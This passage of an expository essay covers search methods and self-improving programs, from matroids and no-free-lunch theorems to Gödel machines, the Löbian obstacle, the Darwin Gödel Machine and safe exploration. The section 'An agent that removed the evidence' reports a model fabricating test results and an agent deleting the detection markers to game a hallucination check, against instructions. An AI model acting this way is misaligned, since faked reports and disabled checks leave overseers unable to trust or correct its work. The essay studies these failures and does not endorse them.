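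The Rado–Edmonds theorem explains the difference. It concerns a set of items and a rule for which combinations are acceptable, where removing items from an acceptable combination always leaves an acceptable one. The combinations form a *matroid* if they also have the *exchange property*: whenever one acceptable combination has fewer items than another, some item from the larger can be added to the smaller to make another acceptable combination. The greedy method takes the highest-weight item it can add at each step. *The greedy algorithm and the independent set polytope* states that this method produces the highest total for *every* choice of non-negative weights if and only if the acceptable combinations form a matroid. The chapter credits Richard Rado with proving in 1957 that the method works for matroids, and David Gale and Jack Edmonds with proving that it can fail for anything else.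 Edmonds's proof appeared in *Matroids and the greedy algorithm* (1971).

Because of the exchange property, the greedy method never has to undo a choice. Suppose the items taken so far all belong to some best combination, and the method now takes *y*. If *y* isn't in that combination, the exchange property lets *y* replace some item *z* that the method could have taken instead. The method chose *y* over *z*, so *y* weighs at least as much, and the new combination is at least as good as the old one. The items taken so far, including *y*, therefore still belong to a best combination.

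If the exchange property fails, the greedy method will miss the best total for some set of weights. Some acceptable combination of *k* items can't be extended with any item from some larger acceptable combination. Suppose each of the *k* items has a weight of *k* + 2, each other item in the larger combination has a weight of *k* + 1, and everything else has a weight of zero. The greedy method takes the *k* items, for a total of *k*(*k* + 2), and can then add only items of weight zero. The larger combination is worth at least (*k* + 1)², which is 1 more. In the job example, "Ann edits" is a single item that blocks both "Ann prints" and "Bob edits". With these weights it is worth 3, while the other two together are worth 4.

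A greedy method can still succeed without a matroid. If Bob were worth 9 as a printer and 1 as an editor, the greedy manager would get the best result. Some other greedy rules are guaranteed to find the best result. For example, a person can attend as many talks as possible by always choosing the one that finishes first among those they can still attend, even though sets of talks that don't overlap need not form a matroid.

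### Removing the dead ends first

Other problems have conditions that the answer must meet instead of weights. Suppose *A*, *B* and *C* can each be 1, 2 or 3, with *A* less than *B* and *B* less than *C*. A solver that starts with *A* = 2 has to set *B* = 3, which leaves no value for *C*, so it goes back.

It can avoid this by first deleting every value that has no partner in a neighbouring variable:

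- *A* can't be 3, because no value of *B* is higher.
- *B* can't be 1, because no value of *A* is lower, and it can't be 3, because no value of *C* is higher. Only 2 is left.
- *A* now has to be less than 2, so it is 1. *C* has to be more than 2, so it is 3.

Here the deletions remove every dead end. If the variables can be anything from 1 to 4, the deletions leave 1 or 2 for *A*, 2 or 3 for *B*, and 3 or 4 for *C*. The solver can then choose either value for *A*, any remaining value for *B* that is higher than *A*, and any remaining value for *C* that is higher than *B*.

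Eugene Freuder gave a general condition for this in *A Sufficient Condition for Backtrack-Free Search* (1982). It depends on two properties of the problem:

- The *width* of an order of variables is the largest number of earlier variables that share a condition with any one variable. In the order *A*, *B*, *C*, the width is 1, because *B* has a condition only with *A*, and *C* only with *B*.
- A problem is *strongly k-consistent* if, for any group of fewer than *k* variables with values that meet all the conditions among them, every other variable has a value that fits with theirs.

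If the problem is strongly *k*-consistent and *k* is greater than the width, a solver that follows the order never has to backtrack. Fewer than *k* earlier variables restrict each new one, and their values already fit together, so consistency guarantees a value that fits them all. The chain has width 1, so it is enough to check pairs of variables. The same is true of any problem whose conditions connect the variables in a tree.

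Checking pairs isn't enough when the conditions form loops. Suppose three countries all border each other and a mapmaker has only two colours. Any two can have different colours, so checking pairs deletes nothing, but two colours aren't enough for all three. The third country to be coloured borders both earlier ones, so the width is 2, and Freuder's condition requires checking groups of three.

The number of checks grows quickly with the size of the group. A problem with 50 variables and ten values for each has 122,500 combinations of values to check for pairs of variables, about 20 million for groups of three, and about 16 trillion for groups of six. Checking larger groups can also create new conditions between variables that had none, which can increase the width and make still larger groups necessary. *Constraint Satisfaction*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that checking small groups takes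 a manageable amount of time but problems of this type are intractable in general. Most practical programs therefore delete what they can with little computation and backtrack for the rest.

### When there is nothing to go on

Suppose one of *N* closed boxes contains a prize, and opening a wrong box reveals only that the prize isn't there. The prize is equally likely to be in the first box the solver opens, the second, or any other, so the solver opens (1 + 2 + … + *N*)/*N* = (*N* + 1)/2 boxes on average. For a million boxes, this is about 500,000. Opening the boxes in a different order doesn't lower the average. Simon's safe without the clicks is the same problem with 10²⁰ boxes.

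Each time the solver learns which half of the remaining boxes holds the prize, the average number of guesses falls by about half. Ten such facts reduce a million boxes to about a thousand, and 20 are enough to find the prize with no wrong guesses.

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved a more general result, one of the *no-free-lunch theorems*. Averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates, all search methods that never test the same candidate twice do equally well after the same number of tests. Suppose there are three candidates, each either good or bad, which makes eight possible problems. One solver tests the first candidate and then the second. Another tests the first, and then the second if the first was good or the third if it was bad. Each finds at least one good candidate in six of the eight problems. Using the first result to choose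 the next test doesn't help, because across the eight problems each remaining candidate is equally likely to be good whether the first was good or bad.

The usual objection is that real problems aren't a random sample of all possible ones. In nearly all the assignments that the theorem averages over, the scores have no more pattern than a list of random numbers. But a bridge with a slightly thicker beam usually carries about the same load, and two points a metre apart on a hillside are usually at about the same height. A method that uses such regularities can do better on real problems, but it then does worse on strange ones that nobody may ever face.

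Chris Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley later made the condition exact. All methods do equally well on average over a set of problems if and only if rearranging the scores in any of those problems gives another problem in the set. In a set where neighbouring candidates tend to have similar scores, rearranging the scores usually destroys that pattern, so the result doesn't apply. The theorems therefore allow a method to outperform blind search, but only if it suits the problems it is used on.

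### Why tinkering slows down in large problems

Even when small improvements lead all the way to a good solution, a solver still has to find them. One method johnswentworth discusses is to try changes at random, as the bacterium *E. coli* does when it looks for food. It swims in some direction, continues if the smell gets stronger, and otherwise turns at random. This works well in water, where it has only three dimensions to search. But someone who designed a bridge by changing parts at random might alter hundreds of beams that were fine before trying the one that fails.

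He imagines a slope in *n* dimensions, where one direction leads downhill and the others are level. A solver that tries one unit in each direction takes *n* steps, but only one makes progress. In three dimensions two-thirds of the movement is wasted, and in a thousand dimensions 99.9% is.

A reader pointed out that the solver could do better by moving a little in every dimension at once. In *n* dimensions, a random step of one unit moves the solver about 1/√*n* units up or down the slope, or about 3% of a unit in a thousand dimensions, and the solver can turn round if it is going the wrong way. johnswentworth agreed with the mathematics but replied that the argument assumes the effort of a test depends on the distance moved, as it does for a swimming bacterium. Testing a new bridge takes about the same effort whether the change is large or small. The dimensions may also have no common scale,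 since a step that is tiny for the thickness of a beam could be enormous for the angle of a bolt.

On a smooth slope, about half of all small random changes are improvements, however many dimensions the problem has. But when there are many dimensions, most of those improvements are very small.

johnswentworth also applies this to the evolution of the eye. A partial eye might seem to matter mainly because it keeps the intermediate animals from being worse off than their parents. He argues that its more important effect is to give selection a direction. Without any advantage from the early stages, a population might survive well enough, but it would have a negligible chance of finding the right combination of mutations among all the others. This doesn't conflict with the evidence that populations can cross fitness valleys, because those crossings need only a few particular mutations.

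Knowing how a system works can remove most of this waste. An engineer who can see which beam broke can start with that beam. Similarly, one way to work out how to adjust a computer program with a million numerical settings is to change one setting at a time and rerun the program after each change, which takes about a million runs. Programmers who train neural networks instead trace the effect of every setting backwards through the steps of the calculation. This gives the same information with about as much computation as a few runs, but it requires access to those steps.

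### What the knowledge costs

All these methods replace trials with knowledge, but the work needed to get that knowledge varies enormously. The proof that greedy choice works for matroids fits on a page and covers every power network of the kind above, so the next planner can use it with almost no extra work. A table of chess endings takes a huge calculation to build, but players can use it in any number of games. Building an oracle for one difficult formula may take as much computation as solving the formula, in which case it saves nothing unless somebody has related questions to ask.

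It also matters whether the solver can get the knowledge without acting. A computer can fill in a chess table without losing a game because it already has the rules. Bellman's calculation likewise assumes that we know where each decision leads, or at least the chances of each result. An engineer with a new alloy may not know how much weight it will bear until somebody loads a sample and breaks it. If Campbell is right that all knowledge goes back to blind trials, somebody once suffered similar losses to learn the rest of what the engineer knows.

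## Can a program prove a change good before trying it?

Sometimes a programmer can show that a change is safe before trying it, because the rules that govern a computer program are already written down. Engineers, by contrast, may have to break a sample of a new alloy to learn its strength. A programmer can replace *x* × 2 with *x* + *x* without running a test, because arithmetic guarantees the same answer. Researchers have designed a program that would rewrite itself only after finding such a proof, and have built others that rewrite themselves first and then test the result.

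### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected reward. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how mathematical statements can refer to themselves. The design has three main parts:

- *Axioms* are the statements that the machine takes as given. They describe the computer it runs on, its own initial code, what is known about its environment, the rewards that different events bring, and the cost of each calculation.
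- The *proof searcher* looks for proofs about possible rewrites. It can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of logic to earlier lines, or recording something it has observed in the machine's memory, so an invalid step can't get in.
- The *switch condition* is the statement that the searcher has to prove before the machine runs a rewrite:

u(switch now) > u(don't switch now)

Here *u* is the expected total of all rewards from that moment to the end of the machine's life.

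The right-hand side of this condition includes the value of waiting, because a machine that doesn't switch now continues to search and may find a better rewrite later. Suppose one rewrite would raise the expected reward from 100 to 110 but prevent any further changes, while a short wait would lead to another worth 150. If its axioms are consistent, the machine can't prove that it should switch to the first rewrite. Schmidhuber calls every switch "globally optimal" in the sense that it is better than waiting for whatever else the same searcher would find, though a different searcher might have found something better.

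A proof concerns the expected reward, so it doesn't guarantee a good result. The machine can be unlucky, like the owner of Bellman's gold mines, or it can prove that a harmful rewrite is useful because an axiom about the environment is false.

A Gödel machine can still make mistakes in the world while it looks for proofs. Its actions during the search are controlled by an ordinary problem-solving program, which Schmidhuber allows to be any standard method that learns from rewards. A robot run by a Gödel machine could therefore bump into walls for years, even if every change it made to its code was proven good first.

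### Trial and error over proofs

The proof searcher generates and tests *proof techniques*, which are short programs that produce proofs, and erases the temporary results of each one that fails. To avoid getting stuck on a technique that never finishes, it works in phases. Phase *i* runs each technique for at most 2^*i* × *P* steps, where *P* is the technique's probability under the searcher's initial weights.

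Suppose the techniques are written in a language with 32 instructions, and the one that works is ten instructions long. Its probability is 1/32¹⁰, or 1/2⁵⁰. If this technique needs 1,024 steps to produce its proof, it first gets enough time in phase 60. By the end of that phase, the searcher may have run about 2⁶¹ steps. At a billion steps a second, that would take 73 years, of which the successful technique needs about a millionth of a second.

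Schmidhuber points out that the delay is a multiple of the time the best technique needs, and that this multiple doesn't grow as the problems get harder. The machine may also prove that it should replace the searcher with a faster one, but it has to find that proof with the slow searcher.

Some proofs should be easy. Schmidhuber gives the example of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher, which is clearly worth a moment's rewriting if the machine will run for a long time. To prove this, the machine only has to show that rewriting has a higher utility than not rewriting, without calculating either one. But Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore a good rewrite if the statement that it's worth making is one of them.

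### The Löbian obstacle

A further difficulty arises when the change is to hand control to a successor that will make its own decisions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it approves successors like itself, which approve successors like themselves, and so on. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this a problem of trust, because the first agent needs a proof that its successors' conclusions will be true.

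Suppose program A takes an action only if it can prove, from a set of axioms *T*, that the action is safe. It could replace itself with program B, which follows the same rule and uses the same axioms but runs faster. A can easily prove that B will act only when *T* proves the action safe. To approve B, it also needs to prove this, for any action B might take:

If *T* proves that the action is safe, then the action is safe.

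By Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, if *T* can prove a statement of the form "if *T* proves X, then X", it can also prove X. If A could prove the line above for every action, it could therefore prove that every action is safe, including cutting off the power to a hospital. As long as *T* doesn't prove false statements, A can't prove the line for every action, even though it seems obvious to anyone who trusts *T*. A therefore can't approve a faster copy of itself by this route.

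A could avoid the problem by working out every action B will take and checking each one. But A would then have to do all of B's thinking in advance, which removes most of the reason for building B.

Another way around the problem is to give B weaker axioms. If A uses *T* plus the assumption that whatever *T* proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses *T* alone. But each generation then has to use weaker axioms than the last, and a program that starts with ten nested assumptions of this kind can approve only ten generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that more elaborate constructions can avoid this decline, but they thought these only partly solved the puzzle. They also left open how a program that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself.

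A program can also trust its successors too much. In Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox, a program has to press a button at some point, but it doesn't matter when. If it can prove that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, it can leave the job to the successor. Each successor can reason the same way, so the button may never get pressed.

A simpler solution is for people to choose *T* and leave it fixed. A then only has to prove that B will act on proofs from *T* and pass the same rule on to its own successors. It doesn't have to prove that *T* is reliable, because the people who chose *T* have taken responsibility for that. The drawback is that no successor can improve the axioms, however much it learns.

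Another option is to accept probabilities instead of certainty. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and comes to treat its own future estimates as reliable. But its guarantees apply only in the long run, it needs an impractical amount of computing, and it doesn't prove that any particular change is safe.

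The obstacle should affect a Gödel machine whenever a rewrite would install a new proof searcher to control later rewrites. Schmidhuber notes that a proof of the switch condition also covers the effects of all later changes. This helps once the machine has such a proof, but it makes the proof harder to find. The obstacle may not affect rewrites that only make the same calculations faster.

### Replacing the proof with a test

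Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that without restrictive assumptions, it is impossible in practice to prove that a change to an AI system will be beneficial. For example, a new testing tool may confuse a program that writes software if the tool was designed for a different setup, even though adding it may seem like an obvious improvement. They therefore built a system that makes a change and then measures the result.

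The system starts with a coding agent, which is a language model together with code that lets it read, write and run programs. The researchers didn't change the language model. The agent could change only the code around it, which at first provided little more than a way to run commands and a crude way to edit files. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. It favours those with high scores and few offspring, but every version has some chance.
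2. The agent examines records of its own attempts at test tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new version on programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of problems in existing Python software, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Through trial and error, the system found changes such as giving agents finer control over editing and letting them make several attempts at a task and pick the best, which is itself a form of trial and error.

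Only 41 of the 80 new agents on SWE-bench could still edit code. A Gödel machine would have had to reject the other 39 without running them. The researchers ran every agent in an isolated environment, so those 39 wasted some computing but did no other damage. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

### Keeping the weaker versions

Zhang and colleagues also ran three restricted versions of the system. The scores below come from the smaller sets of tasks they used during the search, so the Polyglot figures differ from those above:

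| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, the system hardly improved, because one bad change made all the later ones harder. Letting it return to its best agent raised its SWE-bench score by about 17 percentage points, and letting it build on weaker agents as well added about 10 more. The first gain comes from abandoning bad changes, while the second suggests that some agents that seemed like steps backwards led to better ones.

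Chance could explain part of the second gain. But in three runs on Polyglot, the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, well above the 30% scored by the version that always built on the best agent.

Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. This resembles crossing a fitness valley, although the evidence is weaker than in Covert and Lenski's experiment with digital organisms. An agent that can solve 40% of such tasks may easily score six percentage points higher or lower on a sample of 60, so a small drop may not mean the agent was worse.

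SWE-bench has turned out to be a poor test. The researchers used SWE-bench Verified, a version that people had checked to remove unsolvable tasks. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from this version, chosen because models often failed them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of these problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. Leading models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026).

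These faults make the 50% figure hard to interpret, but they don't explain the whole improvement, since the first and last agents used the same language model. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. But the improvements didn't always carry over. The Polyglot run used the model o3-mini to solve its tasks, and when the researchers replaced it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that run's best agent scored 33.3% and the first agent 32.0%.

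### An agent that removed the evidence

Unlike a proof, which has to establish that a change increases the utility defined in the axioms, a test measures only what the testers thought to measure. Zhang and colleagues report a case in which this limitation caused trouble. The language model sometimes wrote that it had run a program's tests and that all had passed, when it had not run them and had made up the results. The researchers asked the system to fix this.

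To detect made-up tool results, the researchers had the agent's code insert special markers in its records whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool instead of using one. One new agent got a perfect score after only two modifications by deleting the code that inserted the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model then had no markers to imitate, so the test could not detect made-up results, though the model could still produce them.

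Another agent honestly scored 1.67 out of 2, partly by removing made-up results from the model's text. A system that selected only by score would have chosen the agent that had disabled the test. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents in this run, and they found that such cheating was more common when they left the code visible.

The Gödel machine could fail in a similar way if its axioms rewarded the absence of markers. It would then correctly prove that deleting the markers increases its reward.

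### Choosing which agents to build on

Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's own test score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be, so they use the descendants' scores instead. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the measure as combining performance across an agent's whole *clade*, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants.

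For example, suppose one agent scores 40% and its descendants score 41% and 42%, while another scores 35% and its descendants score 45% and 50%. The second agent is the better one to develop. Wang's team also proved that, under certain assumptions, a program with access to every clade's true potential could reproduce the behaviour of a Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate this potential by creating and testing descendants, so it still needs trials, although it makes better use of them.

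Other systems let the program change more of itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't alter its archive or the rule for choosing parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a later system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that produces its modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) continues the series with a method called comparative evolution. All of these systems search by testing changes, and none requires a proof before making one.

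### How much of the search is wasted?

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, measured how much effort is wasted in similar searches, where a language model repeatedly edits a program and a test scores each version. They collected 121 runs from four such systems on mathematical problems and programming contests. A typical run produced about 100 programs, but the best one was usually only six edits from the starting program in mathematics and four in the contests. Most of the other edits contributed nothing to the best program, although some may have helped indirectly, since these systems can show the model earlier programs as examples.

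The most common kind of edit changed numbers in the program, such as how many steps to run. Edits that replaced a central part of the method or made the program more efficient were rarer, but both kinds had roughly 1.6 times the odds of raising the score. Adding or removing an outside software library had 3.6 times the odds. That figure is less reliable because it comes from only 104 edits, and because this was the only category where the language model that sorted the edits did not agree well with a human.

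Changing numbers had some use, since it was also more common among the edits that set a new best score than among edits overall. But there was often a quicker way to do it. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs and adjusted the numbers in them with a standard statistical method, using 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the result equalled or beat the best program from the whole run. This method also works by trial and error, but it uses the results so far to decide which numbers to try next.

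The systems also kept restoring code they had deleted. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines an edit added had appeared in an earlier version and been deleted, usually about five rounds before. The proportion rose during nearly every run. The paper's main text describes these lines as identical to the deleted ones, but according to an appendix, the count also includes lines with different numbers and changes to comments or spacing, so the share of exact repeats may be lower. Restoring a line can also be right, if deleting it was a mistake.

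### What makes a model good at searching?

Some language models waste fewer attempts than others. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with the same search procedure on the same eight tasks, such as finding a short route through 60 cities. Models that started with good answers tended to finish with good ones, but this explained only part of the difference in final results. Gemini 1.5 Pro and the much smaller Mistral 7B started at about the same level on the 60-city problem. Gemini then kept improving its best routes, while Mistral kept producing very different ones that were no better.

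Across the tasks, the successful models made frequent small improvements. Producing more unusual candidates didn't improve results overall, and it helped only when the search stayed close to solutions that already worked well. The link between frequent improvements and success is partly expected, because a run that improves its best score more often will usually finish with a higher one. So the researchers also replaced some of a good model's suggestions with those of a model that was worse at making small improvements. Results got steadily worse on the route problem and a bin-packing problem, and less consistently worse on a task of writing instructions for another model. The replacement model may have differed in other ways too, and all the models are now old.

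This search procedure chose parents only from the best fifth of the candidates, so it couldn't show whether keeping the others would have helped. The value of small improvements therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the Darwin Gödel Machine's use of weaker versions. A search can also do both, by making small changes most of the time and keeping weaker versions in case the small changes stop working.

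## Can a good state be reached through safe states only?

The Darwin Gödel Machine could produce 39 broken agents without doing any damage because each one ran in isolation. But when someone changes a system while it is in use, every state along the way has real effects. They need a *safe path*, which is a sequence of permitted steps to the goal in which every state is acceptable.

Sometimes no safe path exists, even for someone who knows everything about the system. Suppose a boiler has two water pumps. If both run, a pipe bursts, and if neither runs, the boiler overheats. An operator who can flip only one switch at a time can't change from the first pump to the second without bursting the pipe or overheating the boiler. More generally, the condition "exactly one of *x* and *y* is true" has two solutions, and changing one variable at a time to get from one to the other always breaks the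 condition along the way.

A slightly weaker condition can make a safe path possible. A canal lock has two gates, and at most one may be open at a time. To change which gate is open, the keeper closes the first and then opens the second. This works because having both gates closed is also acceptable.

The boiler operator could also install a switch that turns one pump off and the other on at the same time. The gap between safe states exists only because the changes happen one at a time, as with two mutations that are useful only together. If the boiler can go ten seconds without a pump, the operator doesn't need the switch. The logical condition doesn't account for how long an intermediate state lasts, but the harm often depends on it.

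### How hard is it to find a safe path?

Computer scientists use the term *reconfiguration problem* for deciding whether one acceptable arrangement can be turned into another through acceptable arrangements only, given a rule for what counts as one step. Takehiro Ito, Erik Demaine and colleagues studied these problems in *On the Complexity of Reconfiguration Problems* (2011), and *Probabilistically Checkable Reconfiguration Proofs and Inapproximability of Reconfiguration Problems* (2024) deals with the difficulty of solving them even approximately. An older example is the warehouseman's problem, in which a worker has to slide crates around a crowded floor into a new arrangement. John Hopcroft, Jacob Schwartz and Micha Sharir showed in 1984 that it is *PSPACE-hard*.

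PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, in any amount of time, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is PSPACE-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE, and PSPACE-complete if it is also in PSPACE. Most computer scientists think that no fast method exists for PSPACE-complete problems, because one would also give a fast method for deciding whether a logical formula has a solution.

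In *The Connectivity of Boolean Satisfiability*, Gopalan, Kolaitis and colleagues studied safe paths that change one variable at a time between the solutions of a logical formula. They found a sharp division that depends on which types of condition the formula may contain. With some types, a computer can quickly tell whether a path exists, and the number of steps in the shortest path is at most a fixed multiple of the number of variables. With all the others, the question is PSPACE-complete, and the shortest path can be exponentially long. In *A Computational Trichotomy for Connectivity of Boolean Satisfiability*, Schwerdtfeger (2013) corrected a minor mistake in this classification, which moved the boundary slightly towards the hard side.

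Finding a good state can be hard even when it is easy to tell whether a path connects two good states. For example, no known method quickly solves every formula whose conditions all have the form "exactly one of these three variables is true". But changing any one variable in a condition breaks that condition, so there is almost never a path between two solutions, which is easy to check. When the conditions have the form "these three variables are not all equal", finding a solution and finding a path are both hard.

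The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how long a safe path can be. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs, the shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves. For 20 discs that is 1,048,575 moves, or about 12 days at one move a second. If the player could lift the whole stack at once, it would take only one move.

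These results concern the worst cases, so a worker in a particular warehouse may find a path easily. But in a hard case, a planner who hasn't found a safe path may have no practical way to tell whether to keep looking.

### States that are safe only for now

A state can be harmless and still leave no way to avoid harm later. Suppose a car is heading for a cliff, and each second its driver can change its speed by at most 1 metre per second. If the car is going at 5 metres per second and the driver brakes as hard as possible, it travels 4 metres in the next second, then 3, 2 and 1, and stops after 10 metres. A car going at that speed 9 metres from the edge is undamaged, but it will go over whatever the driver does.

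In control theory, the *viability kernel* is the set of acceptable states from which it is possible to stay in acceptable states for ever. In this example, a car with speed *v* is in the kernel if its distance from the edge is at least

(*v* − 1) + (*v* − 2) + … + 1 = *v*(*v* − 1)/2

One can find a viability kernel by repeatedly deleting every acceptable state from which all possible actions lead to an unacceptable or already deleted state. The states that remain when no more can be deleted form the kernel. This resembles removing dead ends before a search. It is usually impractical for complicated systems because they have too many states.

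If one can safely remain at the goal, every state on a safe path to it is in the kernel. But a state in the kernel may have no safe path to the goal. A parked car can stay safe forever without reaching its destination, and the boiler can run safely on its first pump although no safe path leads to running on the second.

### Two unmarked doors

The calculation also requires knowing what each action does. Suppose a learner has to open one of two identical doors. One leads to a garden and the other to a pit with no way out. If the learner opens the left door with probability *p*, it falls into the pit with probability *p* when the pit is on the left and 1 − *p* when the pit is on the right. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more, whatever *p* is. Thinking longer doesn't help, because the learner has no information about which door is which.

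Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a mathematical version of this. In one world, action *a* gives a reward of 1 in every round, while action *b* leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second world, the actions have the opposite effects. A learner's *regret* is how much less reward it can expect than the best possible strategy would get. Kosoy defines a trap as a state that forces regret to grow in proportion to time. No method can guarantee that it will avoid the trap in both worlds.

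Theories of learning usually exclude traps. Some assume that the learner can recover from every mistake, and others assume that it returns to the start after each attempt, as in a video game. Kosoy points out that methods designed to learn a wide enough range of worlds without traps eventually enter every trap they encounter.

If the learner may also stay in the corridor, it can avoid the pit by staying there, without knowing anything about the doors, but then it never reaches the garden.

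### A learner that tries everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that a very common aim in learning theory conflicts with safety. The learners in the paper receive a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and later rewards count for less. A learner is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every world whose probabilities a computer could calculate, its expected future reward approaches the best possible from its current position.

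The theorem needs one assumption about the real world, called "No Heaven": no course of action leads towards almost maximal reward for ever. Under this assumption, for any event, with probability 1 either a strongly asymptotically optimal learner will cause the event at some point or the event will become *inaccessible* to it. An event is inaccessible if the learner no longer keeps getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. A learner that can no longer cause its own destruction is called "incapacitated".

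To see why, suppose the learner keeps getting the chance to jump off a roof but does so only five times. Now imagine a second world that is identical to the real one except that a sixth jump brings the maximum reward forever. The learner can't tell the two worlds apart, so it never makes the sixth jump in the second world either. The maximum reward remains available there, but by the No Heaven assumption the learner's reward stays clearly below it, so the learner isn't asymptotically optimal in that world. This contradicts the definition, which covers every computable world. The learner must therefore make the sixth jump, and by the same argument it can never stop jumping.

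If every jump has at least a 1% chance of destroying the learner, its chance of surviving is at most about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) after 100 jumps and 0.004% after 1,000, and it approaches zero as the number of jumps grows. A similar theorem covers learners that are optimal only on average over time.

The theorem gives no date, so the learner might survive for a very long time. It also covers some fairly harmless outcomes. Cohen and colleagues justify the word "incapacitated" by noting that people who have lost every means of destroying themselves have usually lost many other abilities, as when a psychiatric hospital takes away a patient's pens. But a fence round a roof would also make jumping off it inaccessible, and it would restrict people very little otherwise.

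More importantly, the theorem covers only asymptotically optimal learners, so it doesn't show that every learner must take such risks. Asymptotic optimality is a strange standard, since a learner that has fallen into a pit can meet it by doing as well as anyone could in the pit. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He was right not to try, even though it meant he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful.

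AIXI, which maximises expected reward over all computable worlds, doesn't meet the standard, and it may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified AIXI agent that has two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives nothing before some unknown date and 1 after it, but the agent initially assigns a 50% chance to that date never coming. Each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a tenth. At the start, trying the second button raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875, so it is worth trying. But if the agent presses it at step 100 and gets nothing, the estimated chance that it will ever give a reward is only about 1%. Another try would then be worth at most about 0.455, so the agent keeps pressing the first button. It may miss a better reward forever, but it doesn't have to try everything.

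### Expanding outwards from a safe start

A learner can do better than guessing if it starts in a safe state and knows that similar actions have similar results. Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, a method for this, in 2015. The original version uses the same measurement to assess both how good an action is and whether it is safe.

Suppose a factory wants to find the best temperature for a kiln, but its pots crack if their quality score falls below 50. The engineers know that the score changes by at most 5 points per degree. At 200 degrees they measure a score of 70, which is 20 points above the limit, so any temperature within 4 degrees must be safe. They try 204 degrees and get 80, so everything up to 210 is also safe. At 210 the score is 60, so they can go to 212. The score there is 51, so they can go only another fifth of a degree.

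Now suppose the score drops to 40 at 215 degrees and rises to 95 at 230. SafeOpt will never find the 95, because it can't show that the temperatures in between are safe. It guarantees, with a probability chosen in advance, that it won't test an unsafe setting and will come close to the best setting it can reach through safe ones, which may be far below the best overall. A population that accepts only improvements can miss a higher peak for a similar reason. But the engineers could jump straight to 230 if they had another reason to think it was safe.

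The guarantee depends on the limit of 5 points per degree. If the clay has a sudden weakness at 203 degrees, the factory loses its pots. Researchers have used similar methods to adjust medical treatments, where such an error would harm the patient.

Cohen and colleagues list two related approaches. One allows only actions that probably leave a way back to the current state, and the other allows only actions that probably lead to states similar to those already observed. Requiring a way back rules out some good actions, such as selling an old factory and moving to a better one.

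### Asking somebody who knows

A learner facing two unmarked doors needs to ask only one question if someone else knows which door is right. Kosoy's method lets the learner delegate an action to an advisor and watch what happens. In every state, the advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action. It can otherwise be quite bad at the task.

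The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and what the advisor does. It picks one according to how probable each is, plans for a while as if it were true, then picks again. Before each action, the learner checks whether every hypothesis it hasn't discarded implies that the advisor might take that action. If so, the action is safe and the learner takes it. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor.

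Kosoy proves upper limits on the regret and the number of delegated actions. If the learner plans for 10,000 times as many rounds, the limit on total regret rises by a factor of 1,000, so the limit on average regret per round falls to a tenth. The limit on delegated actions rises only by a factor of 10. The learner can still enter a trap if it wrongly discards the true hypothesis, but the method makes this unlikely. The proof assumes that the number of states and actions is finite and that the true hypothesis is on the list.

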